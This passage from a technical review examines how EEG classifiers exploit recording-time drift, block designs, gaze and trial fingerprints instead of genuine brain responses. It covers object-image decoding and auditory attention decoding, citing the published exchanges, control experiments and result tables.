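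If the researchers divided the photographs at random, the recording block was even easier to recognise, because more than 95% of the test photographs came directly before or after a training photograph and the voltage hardly drifts in half a second. Recordings of people listening to speech contain similar trial-specific patterns.

Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2020), in *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, write that "the EEG signal encodes a clock", and that any experiment in which the class depends on the time lets a network use the recording time instead of the brain's response. Mixing the classes removes this dependence, because neighbouring segments then usually belong to different classes.

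### Tests on the original recordings

In *Training on the test set?*, Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) reanalysed the public data from the 2017 study. With the published code, the LSTM reached 93.7% accuracy. A support vector machine, an older method that isn't designed for time series, reached 94.0%, and a small convolutional network reached 97.4%. So the high accuracy didn't depend on the LSTM.

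With the signal shortened to a single millisecond from a random moment in each trial, the LSTM was still right 92.9% of the time. One millisecond contains one voltage per channel. The brain's response to a picture develops over hundreds of milliseconds, so a sample from an unknown point in that response should contain little information about which of 40 objects caused it. Drift is nearly the same throughout the trial, so even one sample contains a lot of information about it.

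Li and colleagues next removed the slow part of the signal with a high-pass filter. The 2017 paper describes a filter that removes everything below 14 hertz, but its authors told them by email that this was a misprint and that no such filter had been applied. With a 14 hertz filter, the LSTM's accuracy fell from about 93% to 32.4%. Removing only frequencies below 5 hertz had a similar effect, reducing accuracy to 29.7%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from very slow changes in the signal, although 30% is still twelve times chance.

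Finally, they trained on five people and tested on the sixth. With the full signal, all five methods scored between 2.7% and 3.4%. This fits the explanation that the networks had learned each person's drift, but it is weak evidence on its own. Brain responses to pictures and the position of the electrodes over the cortex also differ between people, so a network that had learned real responses might fail on a new person too.

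### Mixed pictures and arbitrary labels

Li and colleagues made new recordings of one person to separate the two explanations. The person saw the same 2,000 photographs at the same pace, once in blocks by class and once with the classes mixed. Without the filter, the support vector machine was 100% accurate on the block recording. On the mixed recording, none of the five methods scored above 2.7%. Short film clips of 12 kinds of action gave the same pattern.

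They then gave the mixed recording false labels. Each group of 50 photographs between two black screens got its own number, even though it contained many kinds of object, and the classifiers had to predict that number. The support vector machine was again right 100% of the time, and the convolutional network 95.4%. The numbers were unrelated to what the photographs showed, so the classifiers must have used the time of recording. This is the most convincing of the tests because it shows that the shortcut alone can produce accuracies as high as the published one.

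The journal version, *The Perils and Pitfalls of Block Design for EEG Classification Experiments*, expands the sample from one person to six. With slow frequencies removed, the convolutional network averaged 53.4% accuracy on real classes shown in blocks and 53.3% on arbitrary block numbers. Accuracy on block numbers ranged from 19.2% for one person to 84.1% for another.

### The case for the original data

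Palazzo and colleagues, who include most of the 2017 authors, concede that the missing filter inflated the first result. When they kept only frequencies from 55 to 95 hertz, the original network scored 21.8%. Their newer network, EEG-ChannelNet, scored 48.8% on the same data, nearly twenty times chance, and they argue that very little of this accuracy depends on when the data were recorded.

One piece of evidence comes from the EEG recorded during the black screens between blocks. A network that relies on time should assign a black-screen segment to the class shown just before or just after it. When either answer counts as correct, chance accuracy is 5%, and four networks scored between 3.8% and 9.1%.

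Testing on black screens is a good idea because they contain no object, but the test could miss a network that had learned to recognise the block. The middle of a black screen is five seconds from the nearest photograph, while nearly every test photograph is right next to a training photograph. Palazzo and colleagues themselves write that similarity over time seems to last a few seconds. Such similarity would help the network classify the test photographs but do little for the black screens. The change from photographs to darkness also alters the EEG, which could keep the network from recognising the block.

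They also recorded six people looking at mixed photographs, with 25 per class instead of 50. Their networks scored between 2.1% and 3.0% on the true classes, which is chance, and between 5.1% and 11.4% on block numbers. The reply describes the block result as at most 9 percentage points above chance, taking chance to be 2.5%. The effect is probably smaller, because 1,000 photographs in blocks of 50 make 20 blocks, so chance is 5%.

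The convolutional network from Li and colleagues' study identified block numbers more accurately when trained separately on each person, reaching 19.6%. That is well above chance but far below the 53.3% from the other laboratory, so the time of recording seems to have affected these data less.

The comparison most favourable to the original data uses EEG-ChannelNet, trained on all six people together with frequencies from 14 to 70 hertz. It scored 40.5% on real classes in the block recordings and 15.8% on block numbers in the mixed recordings. If the time of recording were equally easy to recognise in both sets of recordings, much of the 40.5% would have to come from the pictures.

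The block recordings took four sessions with breaks between them, while the mixed recordings took only one. People move and relax during a break, so the signal may be different afterwards. A network that recognises the session can narrow 40 classes down to ten, which it can't do with the mixed recordings.

### Tired viewers and overlapping responses

The reply also suggests that boredom may explain the failure on mixed pictures. The people in Li and colleagues' study watched for 23 minutes with no reported break, compared with about four minutes per session in the original experiment. Attention drops during a dull task, and a bored viewer's brain may respond so weakly that the recording contains little except drift.

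The pace of presentation could matter too. With a new photograph every half-second, the response to one picture is still under way when the next appears. In a block, both pictures belong to the same class, so the overlap does little harm, but in a mixed sequence it makes the classes harder to tell apart.

To support the point about fatigue, Palazzo and colleagues compare four experiments lasting about 4, 11, 23 and 28 minutes. The convolutional network's accuracy on labels that depend only on time was 4.4, 17.1, 50.3 and 61.9 points above chance, respectively. Accuracy rose with session length, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The two short ones came from one laboratory and the two long ones from the other, and the shortest used black screens instead of pictures.

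Both objections are reasonable and weaken the conclusion that mixed pictures can't be decoded, but they aren't evidence that the original network decoded pictures. Palazzo and colleagues' networks were at chance even in the group's own mixed recordings, which lasted 11.5 minutes. The group has yet to show that EEG-ChannelNet can recognise the class in a recording where the class doesn't depend on the time.

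An experiment could keep the advantages of blocks and avoid this problem by showing each class in several short blocks, changing the order of the classes each time, and reserving whole blocks for testing.

### Why filtering doesn't solve the problem

Palazzo and colleagues consider it unlikely that drift affects frequencies above 55 hertz, because a wave that fast completes a cycle in less than 20 milliseconds. But the strength of a fast wave can change slowly. For example, a person's jaw muscles might add a signal of 2 microvolts during one block and 3 microvolts during the next. After filtering, both blocks average zero volts, but the difference in strength remains, and a network can use it to tell the blocks apart.

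Li and colleagues found that their convolutional network could still identify the block number about half the time when the signal contained only frequencies from 14 to 71 hertz.

A filter can also carry drift into the high frequencies. Li and colleagues report that a later version of the original group's code filtered each half-second segment separately. Depending on its settings, a filter may treat the start of a segment as a sudden jump from zero to the current voltage and produce a brief oscillation. The oscillation grows with the voltage, so the filtered segment still contains a trace of the drift. It is unclear whether this affected the results in the 2020 reply.

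### The same pictures in a different order

*Confounds in the Data*, a 2022 comment by Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, continued the exchange by testing EEG-ChannelNet itself. They trained it on the recordings of the six people from Li and colleagues' journal paper. Five had seen the blocks twice in the same order, and one had also seen them in another order. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across people, in per cent; chance is 2.5%. "Filtered" means low frequencies were removed.

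| Training and test data | EEG-ChannelNet, unfiltered | EEG-ChannelNet, filtered | Convolutional network, unfiltered | Convolutional network, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same blocks, real classes | 89.9–98.5 | 3.3–13.0 | 72.3–99.5 | 37.8–70.5 |
| Mixed pictures, real classes | 2.0–2.5 | 1.7–2.8 | 2.2–3.6 | 2.1–2.9 |
| Mixed pictures, block numbers | 79.8–99.4 | 3.2–15.1 | 94.5–100 | 19.2–84.1 |
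| Separate runs, same order | 2.8–11.2 | 2.1–3.4 | 3.8–13.4 | 2.3–5.3 |
| Separate runs, different order (one person) | 1.9–2.9 | 2.6 | 0.2–3.0 | 2.2–2.8 |

EEG-ChannelNet does well only when the time of recording reveals the correct label. The comment says that filtering reduces all classifiers to chance on the block recordings, but in its own results the convolutional network stays above chance. This error understates the researchers' case, because the network can still use the shortcut after filtering.

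The filtered results for EEG-ChannelNet are harder to interpret. It scored at most 13.0% on these blocks but 48.8% on the original data. Palazzo and colleagues could take this as a sign that their recordings contain real responses that are missing here, but the gap could also arise because Ahmed and colleagues trained on one person at a time, which gives a large network little data. In the 2020 reply, training this way lowered EEG-ChannelNet's accuracy from 40.5% to 22.0%.

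A classifier can also infer the class from the time elapsed in a run if the classes appear in the same order in the training and test runs. For one person, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which looks for the most similar training segments, reached 42.3% when trained on one such run and tested on the other. Part of the drift evidently repeats from run to run, so testing on a separate recording is not enough if the class order is the same, as it was in a study by Cudlenco and colleagues.

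### Forty thousand mixed pictures

A network may need more data to find a weak response. Ahmed and colleagues therefore recorded one man looking at 1,000 photographs of each of 40 classes in mixed order. This took ten sessions of about six hours, including setup and breaks, over half a year. Each photograph stayed on the screen for two seconds, followed by a one-second pause, so the responses overlapped much less. Although each run lasted 20 minutes, the average response at the back of the head was clearly visible in all 100 runs, which suggests he was looking at the pictures.

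The convolutional network scored 5.1% and the support vector machine 5.0%. The LSTM from the 2017 study scored 2.2%, no better than the 2.5% expected by chance. With 40,000 trials, guessing would rarely differ from 2.5% by more than 0.2 points, so 5.1% is certainly a real effect, though a very small one. For the ten classes easiest to tell apart, the convolutional network reached 22.0%, compared with 10% by chance. Even this score is slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the classes by their scores on the same data.

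More recordings of the same kind would probably not have helped. The convolutional network scored 3.4% with 100 photographs per class, 5.9% with 600, and slightly less with all 1,000.

Even the 5.1% may not reflect object recognition. To fit the screen, the researchers added black bars at the sides of some photographs and at the top and bottom of others. If portrait photographs were more common in some classes, the network could have used the EEG response to the bars. Mixing the order of the classes stops the network from using recording time as a shortcut, but differences in brightness, colour or shape between the classes remain.

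Ahmed and colleagues suggest that decoding many classes of object from EEG "may even be impossible", but one person, five classifiers and almost no cleaning of the signal are too little evidence for that. In a later test that supports a more moderate view, *Still an Ineffective Method With Supertrials/ERPs*, Bharadwaj, Wilbur and Siskind (2023) summed trials of the same class before classifying them. If each trial has a response of size 1 and noise of size 10, the sum of 100 trials has a response of 100 and noise of about 100, because random noise partly cancels out.

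With these sums, two older methods performed significantly better than chance on a large dataset without the block problem, but EEG-ChannelNet did not. The EEG therefore does contain some information about the class of picture, but a single half-second seems to contain very little.

### Maps from the disputed network

Before the reply, members of the original group had used the block recordings to study how the brain processes pictures. In *Decoding Brain Representations by Multimodal Learning of Neural Activity and Visual Features* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2018), they trained one network to turn an EEG segment e into a list of numbers φ(e), and another to turn a photograph v into a list θ(v) of the same length. The match between the two is

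F(e, v) = φ(e) · θ(v)

The loss for a segment e_1, the photograph v_1 that the person was looking at, and some other photograph v_2 is

L = max(0, F(e_1, v_2) − F(e_1, v_1))

It is positive only when the segment matches the wrong photograph better than the right one.

They made two kinds of map by occlusion. For a map of the photograph, they blanked out small patches and measured how far F fell. For a map of the scalp, they replaced one EEG channel with random noise many times and averaged the drop in F:

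I(c) = F(e, v) − average of F(e with channel c replaced by noise, v)

The photograph maps agreed fairly well with where an eye tracker showed people had looked. On one measure of agreement they scored 0.94, compared with 0.73 for the better of two specialised programs and 0.50 for occlusion maps from an image classifier that did not use EEG. In one photograph labelled "mobile phone", the map highlighted a baby, which had attracted more attention than the phone.

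The scalp maps showed high values at the back of the head, over the visual cortex, for every class. When the researchers used different parts of the half-second, the pattern appeared to spread from there to the front and sides, which they related to the passage from early vision to recognition and thought. For pianos and electric guitars, the maps also highlighted the sides of the head. Palazzo and colleagues connected this with the auditory cortex, since seeing an instrument can call up its sound. They describe the analysis as purely qualitative but say it is important to check that the results match expectations from neuroscience.

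Each class had only one block per person, so the map for guitars can also reflect anything else that was distinctive about the 25 seconds in which people saw guitars. If some of them tensed their jaws during that time, the sides of the head would stand out for a reason unrelated to music. Nothing in these maps pointed to the block design, and a reader who already believed the accuracy had no reason to doubt them, because visual cortex is where anyone would expect a response to pictures.

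The researchers replaced a channel with noise that had the same mean and variance, which could also hide the shortcut. Suppose a network recognises the block only by the average level of one channel, 3 microvolts in one block and 6 in the next. If the mean comes from the segment itself, as the formula suggests, the noise also averages 3 or 6 microvolts. F then stays about the same, and the channel gets an importance near zero although the network uses nothing else. Keeping the variance has a similar effect on a network that uses the strength of a fast rhythm.

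The results for different parts of the signal don't clearly support an explanation based on stages of visual processing either. EEG-ChannelNet scored 39.4% with the period from 20 to 240 milliseconds and 38.9% with the period from 240 to 460. Palazzo and colleagues read this as a balance between early and late processing, but a network that recognises the block should also do about equally well with any period. Extending the later period back to 130 milliseconds lowered the score to 26.3%, even though the network had more of the signal. This drop suggests that some of the differences come from unstable training.

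Li and colleagues argue that the photograph maps show only what an image classifier would use, because each of the two networks serves only as a substitute for class labels while the other trains. Palazzo and colleagues correctly reply (2020) that the loss contains no labels, but two photographs chosen at random belong to different classes about 97.5% of the time. A network that detected only the recording block could therefore get nearly all of the training comparisons right.

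The higher agreement with eye movements is better evidence that something beyond the class mattered, though the comparison also changed how the image network was trained. A control would be to swap the EEG segments among photographs of the same class and retrain. If the new maps of the photographs agreed equally well with eye movements, the individual brain responses would have added nothing.

Comparing the scalp maps across classes could also show whether they reflect what people saw or when the recordings were made. The maps for pandas and elephants should resemble each other more than those for pandas and pizzas if they reflect the images, whereas classes from neighbouring blocks should have similar maps if they reflect time. The published maps are averaged over people and photographs and arranged by class, so a reader can't make this comparison without knowing the order of the blocks.

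### The papers that depend on these data

Besides the 2017 paper, Li and colleagues name seven works whose results they consider doubtful:

- an earlier report by Spampinato and colleagues, with 32 channels and an accuracy of about 40%
- *Generative adversarial networks conditioned by brain signals*, by Palazzo and colleagues, which generates pictures from EEG
- *Brain2Image*, by Kavasidis and colleagues, which does the same
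- a paper by Du and colleagues on matching different types of data
- the 2018 paper with the maps
- a paper by Kumar and colleagues, who recorded 23 people with a single ten-second block for each stimulus
- a paper by Tirupattur and colleagues, who generated pictures from Kumar and colleagues' recordings

The last two papers don't use the disputed dataset, and Li and colleagues can't tell exactly how the data in them were split. But with one block per stimulus and person, any test on a person in the training set must use a block that also supplied training data. Ahmed and colleagues list 14 follow-on works that use the 2017 dataset.

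For the journal version, Li and colleagues also checked 122 EEG classification papers. About a third seemed free of the problem, a third seemed to have it, and the rest gave too little information to tell. Palazzo and colleagues object that the survey doesn't say which paper belongs in which group, so nobody else can check the classification.

The 2017 paper also claimed that brain data could help build a new kind of image classifier. This classifier used a program trained to convert the output of an ordinary image network into the numbers that the paper's LSTM had produced from EEG, and then classified photographs by those numbers. Li and colleagues replaced the EEG numbers with random ones that were merely similar within each class. On another photo collection, the resulting classifier was right 95.9% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary image network alone.

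Palazzo and colleagues reply that the conversion can succeed only if the EEG numbers are grouped by class, which shows that their network learned something from the EEG. The network did learn something, but in a block design, a network that learns only the time of recording also groups its output by class.

### Decoding and reconstructing pictures since then

Mixed order has another pitfall when people see the same photograph many times. *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding* (2024) shows on two widely used datasets that a classifier can learn the response to individual photographs even if its training labels give only their category. As with the video clips in the emotion datasets, this inflates the score when the same photograph appears in both the training and the test set. The paper concludes that several published accuracies may be too high. Keeping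 all viewings of a photograph on one side of the split avoids the problem.

Much of the newer research avoids this leak by testing on objects that were absent from training. In a common test, based on a dataset that Gifford and colleagues published in 2022, a network has to pick which of 200 photographs a person saw. Chance is 0.5%, and by 2025 the best networks were right many times more often than that for people whose data they had trained on. This is much better than the early results with mixed pictures would suggest, but it isn't comparable with the 5.1% on single trials because the test combines 80 viewings of each photograph, which removes most of the noise. A network can also often find the right photograph by its colours or shapes without recognising the object.

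Pictures reconstructed from EEG are harder to judge, because an image generator trained on many photographs can turn a vague hint such as "panda" into a sharp picture of a panda, and the sharpness comes from the generator. Li and colleagues found that nearly all the sample pictures Tirupattur and colleagues had presented as generated from EEG were almost exact copies of ImageNet photographs, some of them mirrored. Palazzo and colleagues reply that the code is public and that the generator passed standard checks of picture quality and variety, but those checks don't explain the copies.

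A useful control is to give the generator EEG recorded while the person viewed a different photograph of the same class. If the output resembles the original photograph just as closely, the EEG gave the generator at most information about the class.

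## Recognising the trial or the gaze instead of the attended voice

When two people talk at once, a listener can follow one voice and ignore the other. Auditory attention decoding uses the listener's EEG to determine which voice that is, so that a hearing aid could amplify it. Some networks reach 95–97% accuracy from one second of EEG, but much of that seems to come from two shortcuts. Listeners tend to look towards the voice they are following, and the attended side usually stays the same for a whole trial, so a network can get the answer by recognising the trial. On trials that were not in the training data, accuracy often falls to about chance. It falls less for methods that compare the EEG with the sound, but these need longer stretches of EEG.

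### Comparing the EEG with the sound, or reading the side

Reconstruction decoders rely on the fact that the brain follows the attended voice more closely than other voices. Geirnaert, Rotaru and colleagues (2024), in *Linear stimulus reconstruction works on the KU Leuven audiovisual, gaze-controlled auditory attention*, describe the standard version. It estimates the envelope of the attended voice, meaning the slow rise and fall of its loudness, as a weighted sum of the EEG just after each moment:

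ŝ(t) = Σ_c Σ_l d_c(l) · x_c(t + l)

Here x_c is the voltage in channel c, l is a delay of up to 400 milliseconds, and the weights d_c(l) come from training data. The decoder then correlates the estimate with the envelopes of both voices and picks the voice with the higher correlation. If the correlations are 0.12 and 0.05, it picks the first. Correlations in real recordings are this low, so chance can easily reverse the order in a short window. *CoupleFlow* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) reports 0.07 to 0.17 for the attended voice in its two-voice EEG datasets.

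Direction decoders infer from the EEG alone whether the person is attending to the left or the right. This would suit a hearing aid, which has no separate clean recording of each voice, and it seems to be much faster. *EEG-based detection of the locus of auditory attention with convolutional neural networks* (Vandecappelle, Deckers and colleagues, 2021) reported a median accuracy of about 81% with one to two seconds of EEG. Later networks reached the 95–97% mentioned above.

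Alavi and Williamson found a simple rule for how accuracy grows with the length T of the window in seconds:

accuracy ≈ Φ(κ√T)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and κ measures how quickly evidence builds up. Their own decoder, which compares EEG with sound, was right 72.8% of the time with five seconds of EEG from the widely used KU Leuven dataset (KUL). That gives a κ of about 0.27, which predicts 61% for one second and 95% only after about 37 seconds. A direction decoder might use a different and stronger brain signal, so the rule doesn't rule out 95% in one second, but a gap this large is a good reason to look for a shortcut.

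### Eyes that follow the ears

People look towards what they listen to even when there is nothing to see. In *Eye Movements during Auditory Attention Predict Individual Differences in Dorsal Attention Network*, 20 people heard a cue to listen to the left or right ear, and their gaze shifted to that side without any visual stimulus. It did not shift when the cue told them to listen for a high or low sound. A sideways glance changes the voltage at the front and sides of the head, as it did in the fist-movement recordings.

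Geirnaert and colleagues point out that participants in the KUL dataset, recorded in 2016, had few restrictions on where they looked. They concede that decoding gaze might work well enough in many everyday situations. Gaze decoding would fail for someone who is eavesdropping, and it isn't what most of these decoders are claimed to do.

To separate gaze from attention, Rotaru, Geirnaert and colleagues, in *EEG-based decoding of the spatial focus of auditory attention*, recorded 16 people who listened to one of two Dutch science podcasts, one played from each side. The experiment had four visual tasks, each with two ten-minute trials about 40 minutes apart. Gaze indicated the attended side only in the static-video task, where a video of the attended speaker stayed on that speaker's side. Five minutes into every trial, the voices swapped sides and the listener had to shift attention to follow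 the same voice.

The model was deliberately simple. Common spatial patterns, a classical method, finds weights w for the channels that make the power of the combined signal differ as much as possible between the classes:

w = argmax (wᵀ R_left w) / (wᵀ R_right w)

R_left and R_right are the covariance matrices of the channels during attention to the left and the right. If a combination of channels has a power of 6 during attention to the left and 2 during attention to the right, the left-to-right ratio is 3. Rotaru and colleagues computed six such combinations in each of 14 frequency bands and gave the 84 resulting values to a linear classifier.

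The table shows median accuracy (%) for five-second windows, with chance at 50%. For "random minutes", the researchers cut both trials of a task into one-minute pieces and shuffled them before the split. For "other trial", they trained on one trial and tested on the other. In the clustering column, they replaced the linear classifier with a method that sorts the test windows into two groups without labels.

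| Visual task | Random minutes | Other trial | Other trial, clustering | New people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the speaker, moving at random | 66.4 | 44.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 |
| Cross moving at random, with background noise | 63.8 | 44.3 | 77.0 | 50.0 |
| Black screen | 69.6 | 41.5 | 71.9 | 51.1 |
| Static video on the attended side | 71.4 | 43.3 | 72.9 | 69.5 |

The last column is the best evidence for the gaze shortcut. On new people, the model was significantly better than chance only where gaze revealed the attended side, so gaze was probably the only signal it could transfer between people.

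The "random minutes" column shows how a trial can reveal the answer. The attended side stays the same for five minutes at a time, and each five-minute stretch is split into five one-minute pieces, about four of which end up in the training set. A model that recognises the stretch can repeat its label. This does not help on another trial, where accuracy fell below 50% in all four tasks.

That drop on the other trial shows that the scores from random minutes are unreliable, but it can't rule out a directional signal from the brain. The drop also occurred with the static video, where gaze revealed the side and the model did well on new people. Ten minutes of training data from one trial was evidently too little for the model to learn even the gaze shortcut in a way that still worked after the signal shifted between trials. For the tests on new people, the model had about 300 minutes of training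 data, and the researchers adjusted the classifier's threshold to unlabelled data from the test person.

### The case for a neural signal

Rotaru and colleagues argued in this early version of their paper that part of the directional information is neural. The model beat chance on random minutes even when gaze was unrelated to the attended side. Removing eye artefacts by three methods made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. With the static video, 64 EEG channels gave higher accuracy than four electrodes around the eyes, so the EEG must contain information that those electrodes miss. Clustering restored the accuracy on the other trial to between 65% and 77%, which suggested that the two directions of attention form separate groups in the data.

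The clustering result is the weakest of these arguments. Each trial had only one switch, halfway through. If the signal drifts so that the second half differs from the first, clustering will find the two halves, which coincide exactly with the two sides. The researchers also used the true labels to decide which group was "left", so the accuracy could not fall below 50%. The amplitude of the filtered signal they show changes visibly at the switch, but they had trained the filter on data that included this trial, and the filter is designed to produce such a difference.

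Trial recognition could also explain why artefact removal mattered so little, since a trial leaves traces in the EEG that have nothing to do with the eyes. In the tasks where gaze carried no information about the attended side, accuracy from the electrodes around the eyes was barely above the significance threshold, and even that may reflect which part of the recording a window came from. Muscle activity is another possible explanation. Rotaru and colleagues cite evidence that small muscles around the ear respond to the direction of attention, and controlling gaze would not remove their signal.

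The strongest support for a neural signal comes from earlier research that linked spatial attention to a difference in alpha rhythm between the two halves of the brain. But Rotaru and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Popov and colleagues in which this difference was closely associated with small shifts of gaze. A signal from the brain can therefore still depend on where the eyes turn.

The published version has a new title, *What are we really decoding?* (2024), and a more sceptical conclusion. It attributes artificially high accuracies to gaze and "trial fingerprints", and reports that performance drops on new trials even when the classifier is retrained on the test trial by clustering. It predicts that deep networks will be more vulnerable than the linear model.

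Some developers of direction decoders blamed their poor results on the dataset, suspecting that it was too small or that listeners could not concentrate with a video moving across the screen. Geirnaert and colleagues responded by applying a linear reconstruction decoder to the same recordings. It was right 86.5% of the time with 60-second windows and whole trials held out. Accuracy was still 85.1% when both trials of the tested visual task were excluded from training, and 70% to 77%, depending on the task, when the decoder was trained only on other people from KUL. The listeners had clearly followed the instructions. However, decoding from a 60-second window is much easier than from a five-second one, so these results don't show that reconstruction would outperform direction decoding at the same window length.

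Some deep direction decoders do work on new trials. *S²M-Former* (2025) reports 76.7% accuracy with two-second windows on the dataset of the Technical University of Denmark (DTU) and 70.6% on Rotaru and colleagues' recordings. The second average has a standard deviation of 18.7 points across people, and several people scored below chance. If that average includes the static-video task, some of the accuracy may still come from gaze. Even so, the results are good evidence that something transfers between trials.

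In *The Impact of Cross-Validation Schemes for EEG-Based Auditory Attention Detection*, Ivucic, Pahuja and colleagues (2024) compared ways of splitting three public datasets for deep networks. They held out whole trials, and also tried a causal split, which trains on earlier data and tests on later data, as a device in use would have to. They report a consistent improvement with the causal split and see promise for devices fitted to one person. But if the earlier data include the start of the test trial, the network can still recognise the trial. A device in use couldn't rely on this, because its user doesn't indicate at the start of each conversation which voice to amplify.

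### A network that works with the wrong EEG

The clearest demonstration of the trial shortcut comes from a related task, in which a network receives a mixture of two voices and the EEG and has to output only the attended voice. *Breaking Shortcut Learning for Cross-Trial EEG-Guided Target Speech Extraction* (Shin, Choi and Lee, 2026) examines a published network of this kind, NeuroHeed, on eight six-minute trials per person from KUL. Each pair of stories occurs in two trials, and the listener attends to one story in the first and the other in the second. The network therefore can't tell which voice is attended from the sound alone, but it can if it recognises the trial.

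When training and test data came from different parts of the same trials, NeuroHeed extracted the right voice 86.9% of the time. Shin and colleagues then replaced each test segment's EEG with EEG from at least 30 seconds away in the same trial. The EEG no longer matched the sound, but accuracy was still 86.6%. When they trained the network from scratch with EEG from one trial paired with sound from another, so that the two were unrelated, accuracy was 86.8%.

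NeuroHeed evidently used the EEG only as a label for the trial. In line with this, a linear classifier could tell from the network's internal representation of the EEG which of the eight trials a segment came from, with 55% to 76% accuracy depending on the trial, compared with 12.5% by chance.

On new trials, NeuroHeed's average accuracy was 37.6%, with a standard deviation of 36 points. Besides bad luck, the way the data were split could explain a score below 50%. To keep the test stories out of the training data, Shin and colleagues put one trial of each pair in the validation set and the other in the test set. The two trials contain the same voices, but the attended speaker is different. A network that ignores the EEG and always extracts speaker A therefore scores 100% on a validation trial where A is the attended speaker and 0% on the matching test trial. Choosing the version with the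 best validation result, as Shin and colleagues did for their own network, would favour such a network. NeuroHeed did fail to generalise, but the 37.6% probably exaggerates how badly.

### Training that makes the trial useless

Shin and colleagues' own method, TRUST-TSE, first trains an EEG encoder to match each segment of EEG with the speech the person was attending to at that moment. The loss for one segment is

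L = −log [ e^(s⁺/τ) / (e^(s⁺/τ) + Σ_j e^(s_j/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity between the EEG and the correct piece of speech, the s_j are its similarities to wrong pieces, and τ is a constant. The wrong pieces all come from the same speaker in the same trial. An encoder that recognises only the trial gives every piece the same similarity. With three wrong pieces, the fraction is then 1/4 and the loss stays at log 4, or about 1.39. To lower it, the encoder has to find out which piece of speech fits the EEG in time.

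In the second stage, the encoder stays fixed and a separate network learns to extract the voice. For some segments (about a quarter of the KUL data), the encoder's output resembles the ignored voice more than the attended one, so the ignored voice becomes the training target. This teaches the extractor to follow the EEG encoder. When Shin and colleagues left these segments out, accuracy on KUL fell from 62.3% to 42.7%.

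The table gives the percentage of five-second segments with the right voice on new trials.

| Network | KUL | DTU |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroHeed | 37.6 | 55.8 |
| M3ANet, another published network | 48.4 | 50.2 |
| TRUST-TSE | 62.3 | 70.4 |
| TRUST-TSE with EEG from another moment of the trial | 45.0 | 49.5 |

The last row matters most because it shows that TRUST-TSE needs EEG that is aligned in time with the sound. However, it picks the wrong voice in more than a third of segments, so a hearing aid that relied on it would be of little use. These scores also come from people whose other trials were in the training data.

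The usual experimental design encourages the shortcut because long trials with a fixed target give a network time to learn each trial's pattern. To avoid this, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) recorded a new dataset without the usual blocks in *Overestimated performance of auditory attention decoding caused by experimental design*.

### Stories that are always the attended ones

Reconstruction decoders can also have data leakage when the same story plays in several trials, because holding out one trial doesn't keep the story out of the training data. If listeners always attend to story A and ignore story B, a deep network can learn to reproduce the envelope of A whenever the EEG contains a trace of it. The reconstruction will then match A better than B, whether or not the test listener is paying attention.

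A balance index measures how exposed a dataset is:

BI = (1/N) · Σ_j |a_j − u_j| / (a_j + u_j)

N is the number of stories, and a_j and u_j are the numbers of times story j is attended and ignored. A story that listeners attend to three times and ignore once contributes 2/4 = 0.5. The index is 0 if every story is attended as often as it is ignored, and 1 if no story ever changes roles. It is 0.6 for the full KUL dataset and 0.056 for DTU.

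Leave-one-paired-envelope-out validation prevents the leak by keeping every trial with the same pair of stories as a test trial out of the training and validation sets. The effect on VLAAI, a deep reconstruction network, can be large. The table shows its accuracy in per cent, with chance at 50%.

| Data | Balance index | One trial held out | Whole story pair held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUL, balanced selection | 0 | 64.9 | 64.9 |
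| KUL, full dataset | 0.6 | 69.0 | 64.2 |
| KUL, unbalanced selection | 1 | 83.2 | 64.7 |
| DTU, full dataset | 0.056 | 65.3 | 66.6 |
| DTU, unbalanced selection | 1 | 68.2 | 63.3 |

On KUL, the apparent advantage of the unbalanced data disappears. The effect is smaller on DTU, where stories repeat less often. A training loss that also pushes the estimate away from the ignored voice makes the leak worse. With this loss, accuracy on the unbalanced KUL selection rises to 89.6% before the correction and falls to 66.0% after it.

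Alavi and Williamson build protection against these shortcuts into their decoder, CoupleFlow, which scores each voice only by how its features and those of the EEG vary together over time. If the EEG carries no information about the speech, no voice has an advantage, however loud or familiar it is. They also keep trials that contain the same speech on the same side of the split. As a control, they gave the decoder EEG from a different trial, or EEG shifted by at least two seconds, and its accuracy fell to chance. They also found that in NJU, another widely used dataset, the EEG doesn't line up with the sound at any delay, so high scores on that dataset can't come from tracking speech.

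### Maps of the attending brain

One reviewer of *EEG-based detection of the locus of auditory attention with convolutional neural networks* asked which features the network used and suggested a scalp map of its weights. Researchers in a few later studies made such maps and interpreted them as showing attention.

*EEG-based Decoding of Auditory Attention using a Deep Attention Network* (Ivucic, Pahuja and colleagues, 2023) reports a direction decoder that was right 72% of the time with one-second windows, tested on people in the KUL dataset who were not in the training data. Testing on new people rules out recognition of individual training trials, but a decoder can still use gaze, because gaze cues carry over from one person to another. The network's channel weights were highest at AF7, AFz and AF8 on the forehead and at T7 and T8 above the ears. The researchers interpreted this as shared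 processing in the prefrontal and temporal lobes, which earlier work had linked to selective listening.

We would expect the same map from a network that detects gaze. AF7 and AF8 are close to the outer corners of the eyes, where a sideways glance produces opposite voltages, and AFz, midway between them, could serve as a reference. T7 and T8 may pick up muscle activity as well as brain activity. The accuracy is also close to the 69.5% that Rotaru and colleagues' linear model reached on new people when gaze revealed the attended side. The map therefore gives no reason to prefer the neural explanation, though none of this proves that the network used gaze.

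Salmi, Lu and Chen (2025), in *SHAP-AAD*, used attribution scores for a practical purpose, to find out which electrodes a hearing device could do without. Their scores approximate the Shapley value, a concept from game theory:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over all sets S of the n channels that don't include channel i, and f(S) is the output with only the channels in S. The result is the average change in the output when channel i is added, taken over every order in which the channels can be added. Suppose two channels carry the same trial pattern, and the output is 1 with either or both of them and 0 with neither. Whichever channel is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each gets 0.5, although either one alone would be enough. An exact calculation is infeasible with 64 channels, so DeepSHAP approximates it by building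 on DeepLift.

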